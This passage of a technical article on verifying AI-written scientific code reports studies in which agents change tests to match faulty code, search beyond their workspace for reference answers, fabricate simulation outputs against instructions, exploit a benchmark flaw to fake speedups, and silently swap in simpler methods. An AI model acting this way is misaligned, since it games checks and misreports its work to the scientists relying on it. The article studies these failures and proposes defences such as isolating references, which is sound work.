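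Using different models helped somewhat. A majority vote of five programs written by different models achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 24% when one model wrote all five. Changing the programming language made a small difference, and changing the style of the prompt made hardly any. No combination of models did better than the best single model. Nogueira and colleagues read roughly 650 of the faulty programs and found that even those that failed different tests often had the same underlying fault.

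The prediction F₁F₂/T treats all tests as equally hard, which the Eckhardt-Lee model shows to be a weakness. Part of the excess in these figures therefore probably comes from hard tests rather than from anything the AI models have in common. The cause makes no difference to someone who relies on agreement between two programs. The figures also come mostly from AI models that were small or old by late 2026 standards.

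A false acceptance requires the candidate and its check to give the same wrong answer, and multiple-choice tests measure more directly how often models do this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions, the figure was 87%. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of those questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

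A numerical result can be wrong in many more ways than a choice among three options, so unrelated mistakes in numerical code would coincide far less often. Mistakes from shared misconceptions would coincide just as often, and models can make them consistently. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that when GPT-4.1 and Claude models gave the same wrong answer to a science question, each tended to repeat it when asked many times. The sample was only 46 questions, and the overlap was not statistically significant.

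Findings differ on whether better models make more independent mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that more accurate models were more likely to choose the same wrong answer, even when they came from different companies. Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger models in their study had failures less like those of other models. These findings may both be right, because one study looked at facts and the other at code, and they measured similarity differently. Until someone repeats the measurements on current models and numerical programs, it is unsafe to assume that better models will share fewer mistakes.

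Models from different companies are not necessarily independent either. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

### Disagreement as a sign of a fault

If agreement is weak evidence of correctness, disagreement is strong evidence of a fault. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, built a test on this that needs no reference. They had a model write several programs for the same task and ran them on the same inputs. Let E be the chance that one of these programs is wrong on a random input, and I the chance that two of them disagree. When two programs disagree at least one must be wrong, and the chance that at least one of two is wrong is at most 2E. So

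I ≤ 2E

If two programs disagree on 10% of inputs, their average error rate is at least 5%. Their disagreement rate doesn't put an upper limit on their error rate. If all the programs give the same wrong answer on every input, the disagreement rate is 0 and the average error rate is 100%.

Valentin and colleagues tested whether disagreement among programs written for the same task reveals errors. They used 16 models and two sets of short programming tasks, with ten programs per task. Disagreement revealed about two-thirds of the tasks on which a model made errors, with no false alarms. Increasing the number of programs to 50 per task raised that share by only eight percentage points. In the remaining cases, the programs agreed with one another although at least some were wrong.

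Disagreement between programs always indicates an error only if each input has exactly one correct output. For numerical code, only disagreements larger than a set tolerance would count, and rounding, random sampling and chaos could still cause false alarms. Within those limits, comparing programs is a useful first check that takes little effort, especially for problems too large for any reference solver.

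### What a conventional reference adds

A wrong output can pass only where the reference is wrong too, so an accurate reference protects against false acceptance even if the candidate is not independent of it. This is the main advantage of a conventional solver over a second model. The numbers below are illustrative. They suppose that the candidate is wrong on 20% of tasks:

| The check | Share of passing candidates that are wrong |
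|---|---|
| Second model, also wrong on 20%, independently; same wrong answer in 60% of joint errors | 3.6% |
| Second model, also wrong on 20%, but on half of the tasks the candidate gets wrong; same wrong answer in 60% of joint errors | 7.9% |
| Conventional solver, wrong on 1%, always in the same way as the candidate | 1.2% |
| Conventional solver, wrong on 1%, independently | at most 0.25% |

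Even in the worst case, the solver does better than an independent second model. This result depends on the 1% figure, which someone has to justify from the solver's tests. Documented accuracy is therefore a stronger reason to use a conventional reference than its separate origin.

Kim, Garg and colleagues measured what happens when a model replaces the reference. They had one model mark other models' answers against its own. It overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It also underrated models more accurate than itself.

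A conventional solver often also has the advantage of using a different method. In the two-spin example, a poor trial state or a search that stops too early can spoil a quantum program's answer, but exact diagonalization uses neither a trial state nor a search. However, both methods start from the same H, so if one person or prompt supplies the wrong H to both, the methods will agree on the wrong answer.

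Models seem especially likely to share mistakes about conventions. In *PRBench*, Qiu, Deng and colleagues (2026) asked agents to reproduce the results of 30 published physics papers. When a paper left out a detail, the agents tended to use the choice most common in their training data, and they sometimes replaced a convention that the paper did state. One paper on the forces inside atomic nuclei described particles by their mass. The agent instead used κ, a parameter from modern software, and then misread the paper's k, a different quantity, as κ.

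The same could easily happen with two spins. If a task defines its operators with the values ±½ and two models use the more familiar ±1, they agree on −1.4142 when the right answer is −0.5590. A conventional solver would reveal the mistake only if the person who set it up had read the definition correctly, since many packages have the common convention built in.

#### Models that have read the reference

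Much scientific software is open source, so a model has probably seen the code of a well-known solver during training, as well as the textbooks the solver is based on. The candidate it writes may therefore partly copy the reference. The studies of correlated errors compare models with one another, so they do not show how much of a solver's code, or how many of its faults, a model reproduces.

Where the solver is right, this does little harm, because a faithful copy of correct code is correct. The comparison still catches new mistakes by the model, but it cannot catch faults that the model learned from the solver. If the Berkeley program for supercooled water had been public and widely used, a model might have learned the program's faulty way of choosing the starting velocities, and the comparison would have seemed to confirm that there was only one liquid.

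An AI-written program also provides little independent confirmation of a solver if it was developed by testing it against that solver. For example, Claude tested its Boltzmann solver continually against CLASS while developing it, so the agreement between them adds very little to the evidence that CLASS is right. The agreement between CLASS and CAMB is stronger evidence because separate groups developed them, although Knight and Leveson found that people working separately can still make the same mistakes.

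### When an agent checks its own work

The candidate and the check are least independent when the same model writes both. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, by Erfan Hamdi, Joel Shor and Emma Lejeune (November 2026), is the most detailed study of this case. It uses the finite element method, which divides an object into small pieces to calculate how it bends, stretches or vibrates. The 17 tasks include modeling metal that deforms permanently, thin plates, and joints that gradually come apart.

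Hamdi and colleagues first asked 15 models to write a program for each task in one go, without running it. Each model had five attempts per task. Claude Fable 5.1 did best, with 87.1% of its programs matching the reference on every input.

In a separate exercise, the models wrote tests. A test succeeded only if it accepted the reference program and rejected every faulty program that Hamdi and colleagues had prepared for it. The ranking changed considerably:

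| Model | Successful tests | Correct programs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.6% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.5% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.3% | 54.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.6% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 53.2% | 82.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.9% | 87.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 36.5% | 32.9% |

Fable wrote correct code for two versions of a plate-bending task in all ten attempts, but none of its tests for those versions succeeded. Luna was better at writing tests than programs. The percentages for code and tests measure different things, so comparing them within a row means little, but the rankings show that a model can write good code but poor tests.

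#### Wrong programs that passed their own tests

Six of the models then worked as agents that could run their code, test it and revise it before submitting. Each used two sets of tools, for a total of 1,020 runs. The agents submitted a program in 926 of these runs, and 249 of the submissions (27%) were wrong. In all 249 cases, the agent had done some kind of check first.

Hamdi and colleagues used AI judges to classify what had gone wrong with the checks. A case could fall into more than one category:

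| Weakness in the agent's checks | Share of the 249 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate coverage | 73.1% | Tested only a perfect cube; the program failed on distorted shapes |
| Reliance on general properties | 70.3% | Took the symmetry of a matrix as proof that the calculation was right |
| Same error in code and test | 28.5% | Misread a material parameter and used the misreading in both |
| Test, or its interpretation, changed to fit the result | 12.0% | Replaced a correct expected stress with one that matched the faulty code |
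| Code changed after the last test | 6.0% | Submitted an untested revision that produced an impossible negative strain |
| Ineffective assertions | 4.4% | Set a tolerance larger than the expected displacement, so zero would pass |

The three judges gave the same classification in only 104 cases, and a fourth model decided the rest, so the percentages are approximate. The judges are language models, so they may also make some of the same mistakes.

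The shared errors, at 28.5%, most closely resemble the fault that Knight and Leveson found, with one agent in place of two programmers. That share is substantial, but poor coverage was more than twice as common. Many of the agents with poor coverage might have found their mistakes by testing a distorted shape or an unusual load. A conventional reference helps with shared errors because its expected values do not come from the agent's reading of the task. It does not improve coverage unless someone also chooses demanding inputs.

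Changing the test to fit the code is a different kind of failure, because those agents had a working check and then disabled it. The remedy is to keep the tests and tolerance where the agent writing the code cannot edit them.

#### A separate tester

Hamdi and colleagues then split the work between two agents. A coder wrote the program, and a tester from a different company wrote tests from the task description. The tester could run the program but could not see its source code or the coder's conversation. It sent back written comments and the names of the failed tests, kept its tests for later versions, and alone decided when to submit.

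With GPT-6 Astra as coder and Claude Fable 5.1 as tester, 79 of 85 submissions were correct. The estimated chance that three runs would all succeed, averaged over the tasks, was 88.8%. It was 84.7% with the roles reversed and 78.8% for the best single agent, Claude Opus 5. This measure is demanding, since a task solved in four runs out of five scores only 40%.

In one run, the tester, Astra, found errors that the coder's own check had missed. Fable, the coder, had written a program for a rubber-like material and checked it against an exact solution, which it matched to about 10⁻¹¹. That solution covered only uniform stretching. Astra tried other loads and shapes, and seven of its 15 tests failed. After one correction, Astra moved the whole boundary sideways, which should have moved the interior point by the same amount. The point ended up in the wrong place, and Fable traced this to a wrong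 derivative. The third version passed all 27 tests Astra had written by then and the final comparison with the reference.

It is unclear how much of the improvement came from separating the roles. Neither Fable nor Astra was run as a single agent that could execute its own code, so their only baselines are the programs they wrote in one go, which scored 79.4% and 68.8% on the same measure. Letting Claude Opus 5 run and revise its code raised its score from 65.9% to 77.1% without a separate tester.

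All six wrong programs that Fable approved were for two related tasks that use the same unusual triangular element. In the first part of the study, the 15 AI models had solved the simpler task in only four of 75 attempts. The second agent therefore helped least on problems that were hard for all the AI models, as the Eckhardt-Lee model predicts.

### Answers that the candidate did not compute

A candidate that gets its answer from the reference is not independent of it at all. If a program prints −1.4142 because the feedback contained that number, it agrees with the solver, but passing is no evidence that it can calculate an energy. Held-out inputs expose a program that has stored old answers, but not one that can access the reference while it runs, because it can get the new answers too.

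In preliminary runs of the finite element study, some agents tried to find the reference programs outside their workspace, so Hamdi and colleagues moved one of the two tool sets into an isolated environment. That environment still had internet access, and some agents downloaded files from the public collection of an earlier version of the benchmark. The collection did not contain the new tasks, but when a benchmark is published or a solver is widely used, the answers themselves may be online.

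Agents also invent results. In several PRBench tasks, an agent wrote a plausible simulation, ran into crashes or slow convergence, and then filled the output files with values from simple formulas or numbers written directly into the code, which the instructions explicitly forbade. One agent built what looked like a complete program for a chain of quantum particles, but its figures came from exponential curves with preset constants, not from the simulation. Qiu and colleagues caught this because they had reference data, and several of the figures differed from it by orders of magnitude. The agents in that study used models from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do this less often.

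Checking against a reference is a good defence against invented results when the agent cannot read the reference values, because made-up numbers are unlikely to match them. An agent that can read the values can make up numbers that match.

#### Speedups that were too good

Benchmarks for graphics-processor code add another incentive because they typically check a program's output against a reference and then score the program by how much faster it runs. A program that obtains the answer without doing the work can therefore look correct and very fast.

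In February 2025, Sakana AI announced an agent that wrote such code and reported speedups of 10 to 100 times over standard software. Users who examined the programs soon found that one with a very large reported speedup was slower than the original. The company acknowledged that the agent had found a flaw in the evaluation that let some programs avoid the correctness check, and it revised its claims.

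An implausible speed is a useful warning because hardware limits how fast a program can run. If a program has to read 4 gigabytes of data and the processor can move 2 terabytes per second, it needs at least 2 milliseconds. A reported time of 0.1 milliseconds means that it did not read all its input, even if its output matches the reference. Similarly, a simulation that finishes much faster than its number of steps allows has probably not performed them all.

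#### Keeping the reference out of reach

Telling the model not to take shortcuts helps, as Linghu and Wang found with differential equations, but PRBench shows that agents do not always follow such instructions through a long task. Making the shortcut impossible is safer. The candidate should run in an environment that contains its inputs and the libraries it needs, with no access to the internet, the reference code, the expected values or the program that compares them. It should write its output to a file, which a separate process then compares with the reference. If the reference runs only after the candidate has finished, the candidate has no answer to find. Feedback to the model should also leave out the expected value.

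Access to the reference can be very helpful for finding faults, as it was in the CLASS and STAR projects, and isolation loses this benefit. A developer can keep it by allowing access during development and removing it for the final test, which should use new inputs. Someone should also read the finished code to make sure that it does not call the reference or contain its values. These steps do not remove what the model learned about a public solver during training. A second reference, written by other people and using a different method, is the best protection against faults the model may have picked up in training.

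## Right numbers from the wrong equations

Even a second, independent reference does not help if all the programs solve the wrong problem. Someone may have misread the task and used equations the scientist did not intend, or the intended equations may describe the world badly.

Suppose that, in the two-spin example, whoever sets up the calculation misreads the task and points the magnetic field along the up–down axis instead of at right angles to it. The energy operator becomes −J Z₁Z₂ − h(Z₁ + Z₂), and for J = 1 and h = 0.5 its lowest energy is −2. A candidate and an exact diagonalization of the same operator would both print −2.0000, although the right answer is −1.4142.

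Suppose both programs implement H correctly, but the real pair of atoms has a weak extra coupling, −g X₁X₂ with g = 0.05, that H leaves out. Both programs give 0.4142 for the gap between the two lowest levels. The gap in the real pair is √(J² + 4h²) − J + 2g, so an experiment would measure 0.5142. Comparing the programs with each other cannot reveal this difference of 0.1, because both leave out the extra coupling.

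### Simulations that run but solve another problem

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, measured how often language models set up the wrong equations. They used MOOSE, an established open-source program for simulating heat, stress and flow. A MOOSE user does not write a solver. The user writes an input file that lists the parts of the problem, and each part adds a known piece to the equations:

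| Part of the input file | What it adds |
|---|---|
| HeatConduction | The spread of heat through the material |
| HeatConductionTimeDerivative | The change of temperature over time |
| BodyForce | A source, such as internal heating |
| DirichletBC | A fixed value at a boundary |
| ConvectiveHeatFluxBC | Heat loss at a boundary to air or liquid flowing past |

A reader can therefore work out from the file alone which equations MOOSE will solve. Song and colleagues used this idea to build MooseBench, a benchmark of 220 tasks described in ordinary engineering language. Nearly half concern heat conduction, and the rest cover flow through porous rock, the bending and permanent deformation of solids, and the growth of different phases inside a material. An expert wrote a correct input file for each task.

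The scoring needs no simulation:

1. A script reads the model's input file and notes whether the problem changes over time.
2. It looks up each part in a table and records the variable, the kind of term and the coefficient. It treats boundary conditions, starting conditions and material properties in a similar way.
3. It matches the variables to those in the expert's file by the terms that act on them, so different names do not matter.
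4. It checks every item in the expert's equations against the reconstructed ones.

Each check has a weight. A missing time derivative costs 4 points, a wrong main term 3, the wrong type of boundary condition 2 and a wrong value 1. The result is the *Intent Fidelity Score*:

score = 1 − (weight of failed checks)/(weight of all checks)

One error Song and colleagues describe is a wrong boundary condition. The task asked for convective cooling on the right side of an object, with heat leaving at a rate q = h(T − T∞), where T is the surface temperature, T∞ = 20 is the temperature of the surroundings and h = 2 is the strength of the cooling (not the magnetic field here). The model instead fixed the surface temperature at 20. The simulation ran normally, but temperatures near that side were off by about 80 degrees.

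A simple wall shows why the error is so large. Suppose the wall is 0.1 metres thick, conducts heat with k = 3 watts per metre per degree, and has its left face at 100 °C. In the steady state, the heat that crosses the wall equals the heat that leaves it:

(k/0.1)(100 − T) = h(T − 20)

With h = 2 this gives T = 95 °C and a heat loss of 150 watts per square metre. Fixing the right face at 20 °C gives a heat loss of 2,400 watts per square metre, sixteen times too much. The two conditions give almost the same result when the cooling is very strong. At h = 3,000 the correct surface temperature is 20.8 °C, so the mistake would hardly show in a test with strong cooling.

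If the checks for this wall covered only the conduction term (3 points) and the types of the two boundary conditions (2 points each), the wrong file would score 1 − 2/7, or 0.71. That is below the 0.85 that Song and colleagues required to count a file as faithful.

### What feedback on the equations adds

They then compared two ways of repairing the files. In one, the model received MOOSE's run log and fixed whatever had gone wrong. In the other, it first wrote a list of the equations it thought the task required. The script reconstructed the equations from the model's file, compared them with that list, and reported any differences to the model. Both used the same support software to fill in missing technical settings. The table gives shares of all 220 tasks:

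| Model | Runs but scores below 0.85: run log | Runs but scores below 0.85: equations | Runs and scores at least 0.85: run log | Runs and scores at least 0.85: equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 31.4% | 43.2% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.0% | 30.0% | 42.3% | 56.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 39.1% | 27.7% | 35.0% | 60.0% |

When repair was guided by the run log alone, about half of the files that ran described the wrong problem. With feedback on the equations, about a third did. The test for running was lenient, since a file passed if MOOSE began to solve it before reporting an error, or if it produced no error within two seconds. The models are several generations old, so current ones probably make fewer of these mistakes.

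Using run logs to repair a file can even make it worse. When MOOSE reports that part of a file refers to an undefined material property, the easiest repair is to delete that part. In one elasticity task, a model removed the stress terms, and the score fell from 0.61 to zero. In a separate experiment, Song and colleagues allowed a model to simplify tasks to get them running. It replaced a two-dimensional simulation of carbon diffusing into hot steel with a one-dimensional simulation that had no carbon.

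Part of the improvement came from listing the equations, before any feedback. In another set of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.744 when it wrote the file directly, 0.800 when it listed the equations first, and 0.816 when it also received feedback. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the feedback contributed more than the list. Asking for the equations before the code still seems worth doing, since it takes little effort.

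### A reference with the same misreading

A correctly configured reference solver would catch many of these errors. For the wall, it would return 95 °C where the candidate has 20 °C. Song and colleagues made and ran 30 pairs of correct and faulty input files. Every simulation converged, so checking only whether the files ran would have revealed no errors. But some wrong coefficients noticeably changed the temperatures or other computed fields while the score stayed near 1, so comparing outputs would have caught errors that the score did not reveal.

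A check against a reference solver can miss an error if the same misreading shaped both the code and the solver's input file. MOOSE has a long record as a solver, but that record is not evidence that a new input file describes the right problem. Suppose an agent writes a heat-flow program and checks it against MOOSE. If it misunderstands "convective cooling", it may fix the surface at 20 °C in both, and the two will agree to many digits.

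The feedback in MooseBench has the same weakness. During revision, the script compared the file with the model's own list, because outside a benchmark nobody has the expert's version. If the model misread the task when it wrote the list, a file with the same mistake would pass. This probably accounts for some of the 28–31% of files that still ran with the wrong equations. Song and colleagues found that the quality of the list predicted the quality of the finished file.

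To avoid this, whoever configures the reference should work from the original task, without looking at the candidate or the model's summary of it. The scientist who set the task should also read the equations before anyone compares numbers. A list of terms and boundary conditions may fit on half a page, so it is much easier to check than the code.

A perfect score would not show that the simulation is right. The score does not cover:

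- the grid, the convergence of the solver or the discretization error;
- the shape of the object;
- material properties that MOOSE calculates through several steps;
- coefficient errors of up to 10%, which count as a match;
- any comparison with measurements.

A tenfold error in a conductivity may lower the score by only a point, so Song and colleagues added a second score for coefficients and materials. Of the 176 files for which they could calculate it, 32 scored well on the equations but badly on these values. The method also depends on software that states its equations part by part. They tried it on four other simulation languages with some success, but it would not work on an ordinary Python program that mixes the equations with loops and array operations.

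A plain-language description of a simulation sometimes has no single correct reading. In *Agentic Scientific Simulation*, Lie, Møyner and colleagues (2026) built JutulGPT, an agent that sets up simulations of underground flow. Their simulator finishes a run only if mass is conserved and the solver has converged, so a finished run is stronger evidence than a lack of error messages. But they point out that a description usually leaves choices open, and that different choices can give models that are physically valid but scientifically distinct. JutulGPT records its assumptions or asks the user, but it cannot record a choice it didn't notice because the simulator's default settings had already made it.

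Lie and colleagues also had the agent rebuild a known model from increasingly vague descriptions. The differences between the rebuilt models revealed choices that the descriptions had left open. Before configuring a reference, a developer could similarly ask two people or two models to write down the equations separately, then compare the lists. Matching lists could still be wrong, since models often share misconceptions, but the developer could ask the scientist to resolve each difference.

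### When the equations are only approximately true

Even if everyone has read the task correctly, the equations may not describe the real system well enough. The best evidence on how this differs from a programming error comes from *density functional theory*, the standard approximate method for electrons in solids, which physicists and chemists were using in more than 15,000 papers a year by 2016.

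Solving the full quantum equations for all the electrons in a crystal is impossible in practice. Density functional theory replaces these equations with ones for the electron density, which gives the amount of electronic charge at each point in space. This is exact in principle, but one term, the *exchange-correlation functional*, has no known exact form. Physicists use approximations to it, and one of the most common is PBE (Perdew-Burke-Ernzerhof). Choosing a functional fixes the equations, so every correct program that uses it should give nearly the same answer.

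For a long time, density functional theory programs disagreed with one another. Published PBE values for the spacing of atoms in silicon differed by about 0.05 ångströms, roughly as much as they differed from experiment. *Reproducibility in density functional theory calculations of solids* (Lejaeghere, Bihlmayer and colleagues, 2016) measured how well the programs agreed. For the study, 69 developers and expert users ran 15 programs in 40 versions on crystals of 71 elements, for a total of 18,602 calculations.

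For each crystal, they calculated how the energy E changes with the volume V and compared the curves from two programs, a and b:

Δ = √( average of [E_a(V) − E_b(V)]² )

Δ is averaged over volumes within 6% of the lowest-energy volume. Lejaeghere, Van Speybroeck and colleagues (2012) had used Δ earlier to compare three programs, in *Error estimates for solid-state density-functional theory predictions*. They line up the lowest points of the two curves before calculating Δ, so an error that adds the same amount to the energy at every volume does not affect it. Such an error could still matter when comparing the energies of different compounds.

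The most reliable programs are *all-electron* codes, which treat every electron explicitly. Averaged over the 71 crystals, no two of these differed by more than 1.0 millielectronvolt (meV) per atom, or about 0.4% in volume. Faster programs replace the inner electrons with a simplified force called a *pseudopotential*. The best of them did about as well, but older pseudopotentials did worse. One set from 1998 differed from the all-electron codes by 6.5 meV per atom, while its 2015 successor differed by 0.7 meV. The spread for silicon had fallen to 0.01 ångströms.

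The error of PBE itself is much larger. *How Accurate Are Different DFT Codes?* (2014), from the Swedish supercomputing centre NSC, gives it as 23.5 meV per atom.

| What is compared | Difference (meV per atom) |
|---|---|
| Three all-electron codes on osmium, with nearly identical settings | 0.02–0.04 |
| All-electron codes, averaged over 71 elements | At most 1.0 |
| Different high-precision experiments on copper, silver and gold | 1.0 |
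| PBE and experiment | 23.5 |

A fourth code differed from the three in the osmium test by about 0.2 meV. Lejaeghere and colleagues attribute part of this to a different formula for the effects of relativity on the electrons. The comparison exposed this difference only because the programs did not all use the same formula. It could not expose the 23.5 meV error from PBE, because they all used PBE.

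### A larger comparison, mostly of crystals that do not exist

Bosoni, Beal and colleagues (2023) extended the work to 960 crystals in *How to verify the precision of density-functional-theory implementations*. For each of the first 96 elements, they took four simple crystal structures and six oxides, and calculated the energy curves with two all-electron codes, FLEUR and WIEN2k. The volumes agreed to within 0.1% for 93% of the crystals. The curves met the stricter of the study's two standards, excellent agreement, for 883 of the 960 crystals, and failed the looser standard for only four. FLEUR and WIEN2k use closely related methods, so their agreement is weaker evidence against a shared error than the agreement between more varied programs in the 2016 study.

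Most of the 960 crystals are not stable in nature, but they still work for checking programs because the equations have a solution whether or not anyone could make the crystal. They also let Bosoni and colleagues test unusual arrangements of atoms that experiments cannot reach.

The calculations also leave out magnetism. Both programs treat iron as non-magnetic, so they can agree closely on the volume of a kind of iron that differs from the metal in a magnet. Bosoni and colleagues state that their work is verification, not validation, and warn others to use the same settings when comparing new results with theirs. In one erbium crystal, for example, changing how the program spreads electrons over nearby energy levels moves the lowest point of the curve to a very different volume.

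For real materials, results from the best programs differ from experiment much more than they differ from each other. *High-throughput DFT calculations of formation energy, stability and oxygen vacancy formation energy* compared calculated and measured crystal dimensions for 113 compounds and found an average difference of 0.82%. A 0.1% difference in volume is only about 0.03% in length, so the gap between theory and experiment is more than twenty times as large. This comparison is rough because the two studies cover different crystals.

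Two programs can use the same functional name for different equations. Revised versions of PBE have the same form and differ only in two constants, so a task that asks for "a PBE-type functional" can be misread. Published formulas can also be wrong. *Reproducibility of density functional approximations* (2023) reports many incorrect functional forms among recent approximations, which Lehtola and Marques found while adding them to Libxc, a shared library of functionals. They also complain that reliable reference values are often missing. Two programs that take a functional from the same library will share any mistake in it, even if the rest of their code differs.

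Agreement on one functional does not show that programs will agree on others. Hybrid functionals add a term that programs calculate in quite different ways, and *Reproducibility of Hybrid Density Functional Calculations for Equation-of-State Properties and Band Gaps* (2022) warns that the good results for PBE may not carry over to hybrids.

### What comparison can rule out

The difference between a measurement and a program's output has three parts:

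measured − computed = (measured − real value) + (real value − exact solution of the equations) + (exact solution − computed)

A simulation's result can differ from an experiment's because of errors in the measurement, errors in the equations, and numerical or programming errors. Comparing two programs tests only for numerical and programming errors. Even when those are small, the error in the equations can be any size. This is why agreement between codes is not validation, and why Trucano and colleagues objected so strongly to treating it as such.

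This is also the best argument for comparing codes. When theory and experiment disagree, a physicist has to decide whether to blame the measurement, the equations or the program. If several separately written programs agree to within 1 meV and all miss the experiment by 20 meV, a coding error is very unlikely, because every program would need an error with almost the same effect. The physicist can then look for a better functional or check the measurement. When published values for silicon differed from each other as much as from experiment, nobody could tell from a single program's result that a coding error was unlikely.

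A developer can use the same argument for a new program. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ARES*, describe a new density functional code and check each numerical component against Quantum ESPRESSO, an established program, using the same inputs. ARES reports each term of the total energy separately, so a user who compares them one at a time can see errors that would cancel in the total. For six materials, the electron energies near the level most important for electrical behaviour differed between the two programs by a median of less than 0.4 meV. If ARES disagrees with an experiment on one of those materials by much more than that, a developer has little reason to suspect the code first. This does not apply to magnetic materials, whose magnetism ARES cannot yet model.

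Liu and colleagues also found that their version of PBE handles part of the functional differently from Libxc's. They have not yet resolved the difference. A developer who had compared only with programs that call Libxc would have had to decide whether to copy Libxc's version without knowing which was right.

In the two-spin example, the programs give a gap of 0.4142 and the experiment gives 0.5142. Since a coding error is unlikely, the physicist might suspect that the extra coupling explains the difference. But a field of 0.5685 instead of 0.5 would also give 0.5142, so the magnet may be badly calibrated. Computing more digits would not distinguish the two explanations, but measuring the gap with the field switched off would. That gap would be 0.1 with the extra coupling and zero if only the calibration were wrong.

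For the same reason, a developer should be careful about using experimental data as the reference in a revision loop. If the target is 0.5142 and the model is allowed to change anything in the program, it can pass by raising the field to 0.5685. The program would then match the measurement but describe both the magnet and the atoms incorrectly. This is another reason to verify the code before comparing it with experiment.

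## Checks that work without a reference solver

A developer can verify a program without comparing it with another. One way is to choose a solution first, then construct a problem that it solves. Another is to examine how the output changes when the grid, the inputs or the data change. These checks can find faults that a candidate shares with its reference, and some work on problems too large for any reference solver.

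### Choosing the answer first

Differential equations can be very hard to solve, but finding one that a given function satisfies requires only differentiation. The *method of manufactured solutions* uses this. The developer picks a function, substitutes it into the equations and calculates the extra term, called the *source term*, that makes the function an exact solution. The program then solves the equations with that source term, and its output should match the chosen function.

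The heat equation for a rod of length 1 makes a good example. Let u be the temperature and Q the heat supplied at each point, and hold both ends at zero:

∂u/∂t = ∂²u/∂x² + Q(x, t)

Suppose the developer chooses

u(x, t) = e^(−t) sin(πx)

which is zero at both ends. Differentiating gives ∂u/∂t = −u and ∂²u/∂x² = −π²u, so the source term has to be

Q = ∂u/∂t − ∂²u/∂x² = (π² − 1) e^(−t) sin(πx)

The developer gives the program this Q and the starting temperature, sin(πx). At t = 1, the temperature at the middle of the rod should be e^(−1), or about 0.3679.

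No real rod has to heat up like this, because verification only checks whether the program solves its equations. Roache (2019) argues in *The Method of Manufactured Solutions for Code Verification* that unrealistic solutions often make better tests, since realistic ones may barely test some of the equations' terms. Some early accuracy claims for commercial fluid-flow programs relied on flows so simple that the terms for the fluid carrying itself along were zero. Roy, in *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation*, recommends smooth functions that have no zero derivatives and keep the equation's terms similar in size.

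Even a function that meets these conditions can hide a fault. *A Reproducible Demonstration of AI-Assisted Scientific Workflow on Canonical Benchmarks* (Fung, 2026) tested an AI-written program for the two-dimensional equation −(∂²u/∂x² + ∂²u/∂y²) = f using the solution sin(πx) sin(πy). This function's second derivatives in x and y are equal everywhere, so a program that calculated the x-derivative twice and never the y-derivative would pass. Changing the solution to sin(πx) sin(2πy) would expose the error.

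The source term has to come from the equations the scientist intended. If the model derives it from a misreading of the task, the program will still pass.

### Halving the grid spacing

Comparing the output with a manufactured solution on a single grid still requires a tolerance. Running the program on several grids gives a stronger test. For a fine enough grid with spacing h, the discretization error is roughly

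E ≈ C hᵖ

where C is a constant and p is the *order of accuracy*. Theory gives the order a numerical method should have. The developer can measure the order the program actually has from the errors on two grids whose spacings differ by a factor r:

p = ln(E_coarse/E_fine)/ln r

Roy lists four standards for verifying code, from weakest to strongest: an expert thinks the output looks right, the error is small, the error shrinks as the grid gets finer, and the error shrinks at the expected rate. For a second-order method, halving the grid spacing should cut the error to a quarter.

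Suppose the program for the rod uses the *Crank-Nicolson* method, which averages the heat flow and the source over the start and end of each time step. It is second-order if the time step shrinks along with the grid spacing. A faulty version uses the source at the start of the step instead of the average. These are the errors in the middle of the rod at t = 1, with the time step equal to the grid spacing:

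| Spacing | Error, correct program | Order | Error, faulty program | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00335 | | 0.02190 | |
| 0.05 | 0.00083 | 2.01 | 0.01005 | 1.12 |
| 0.025 | 0.00021 | 2.00 | 0.00481 | 1.06 |
| 0.0125 | 0.00005 | 2.00 | 0.00235 | 1.03 |

With a spacing of 0.025 and a tolerance of 0.005, both programs pass. A finer grid would make the faulty program's error even smaller. But its order of convergence is close to 1 when it should be 2, which shows that something is wrong.

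A wrong coefficient shows up even more clearly. If the program sets the rod's thermal conductivity 1% too low, the error levels off at about 0.0041. That is also within the tolerance, but the measured order drops to 0.05 between the two finest grids because the error has almost stopped shrinking.

When nobody knows the exact solution, three grids can still give an order. If f₁, f₂ and f₃ are the results on the fine, medium and coarse grids, then

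p = ln[(f₃ − f₂)/(f₂ − f₁)]/ln r

For the program with the wrong conductivity, the three finest grids give p = 2.00. The program converges at the expected rate, but to the solution of a slightly different equation. Convergence alone therefore cannot show that the program contains the right equations, so the manufactured solution is also needed.

The order test is very sensitive. Roache reports that a first-order formula at a single boundary point can reduce the whole solution to first order, even though it may hardly change the size of the error. This sensitivity also causes false alarms, because an iterative solver that stops too early can spoil the measured order. Roy therefore advises keeping iteration and round-off errors at least a hundred times smaller than the discretization error.

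Measuring the order also helps catch two bad habits of coding agents. *Audit-Grade Harness for Agent-driven Scientific Computation Workflows* describes agents that substitute a simplified method without telling the user. If the simpler method has a lower order than the one requested, the test will reveal the swap. The other is guessing a manufactured solution from its source term and printing the formula, as GPT-5.2 did in Linghu and Wang's study. Such a program has no discretization error, so its error stays at round-off level on every grid, which would be suspicious for most numerical methods.

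### Mistakes planted in a fluid-flow code

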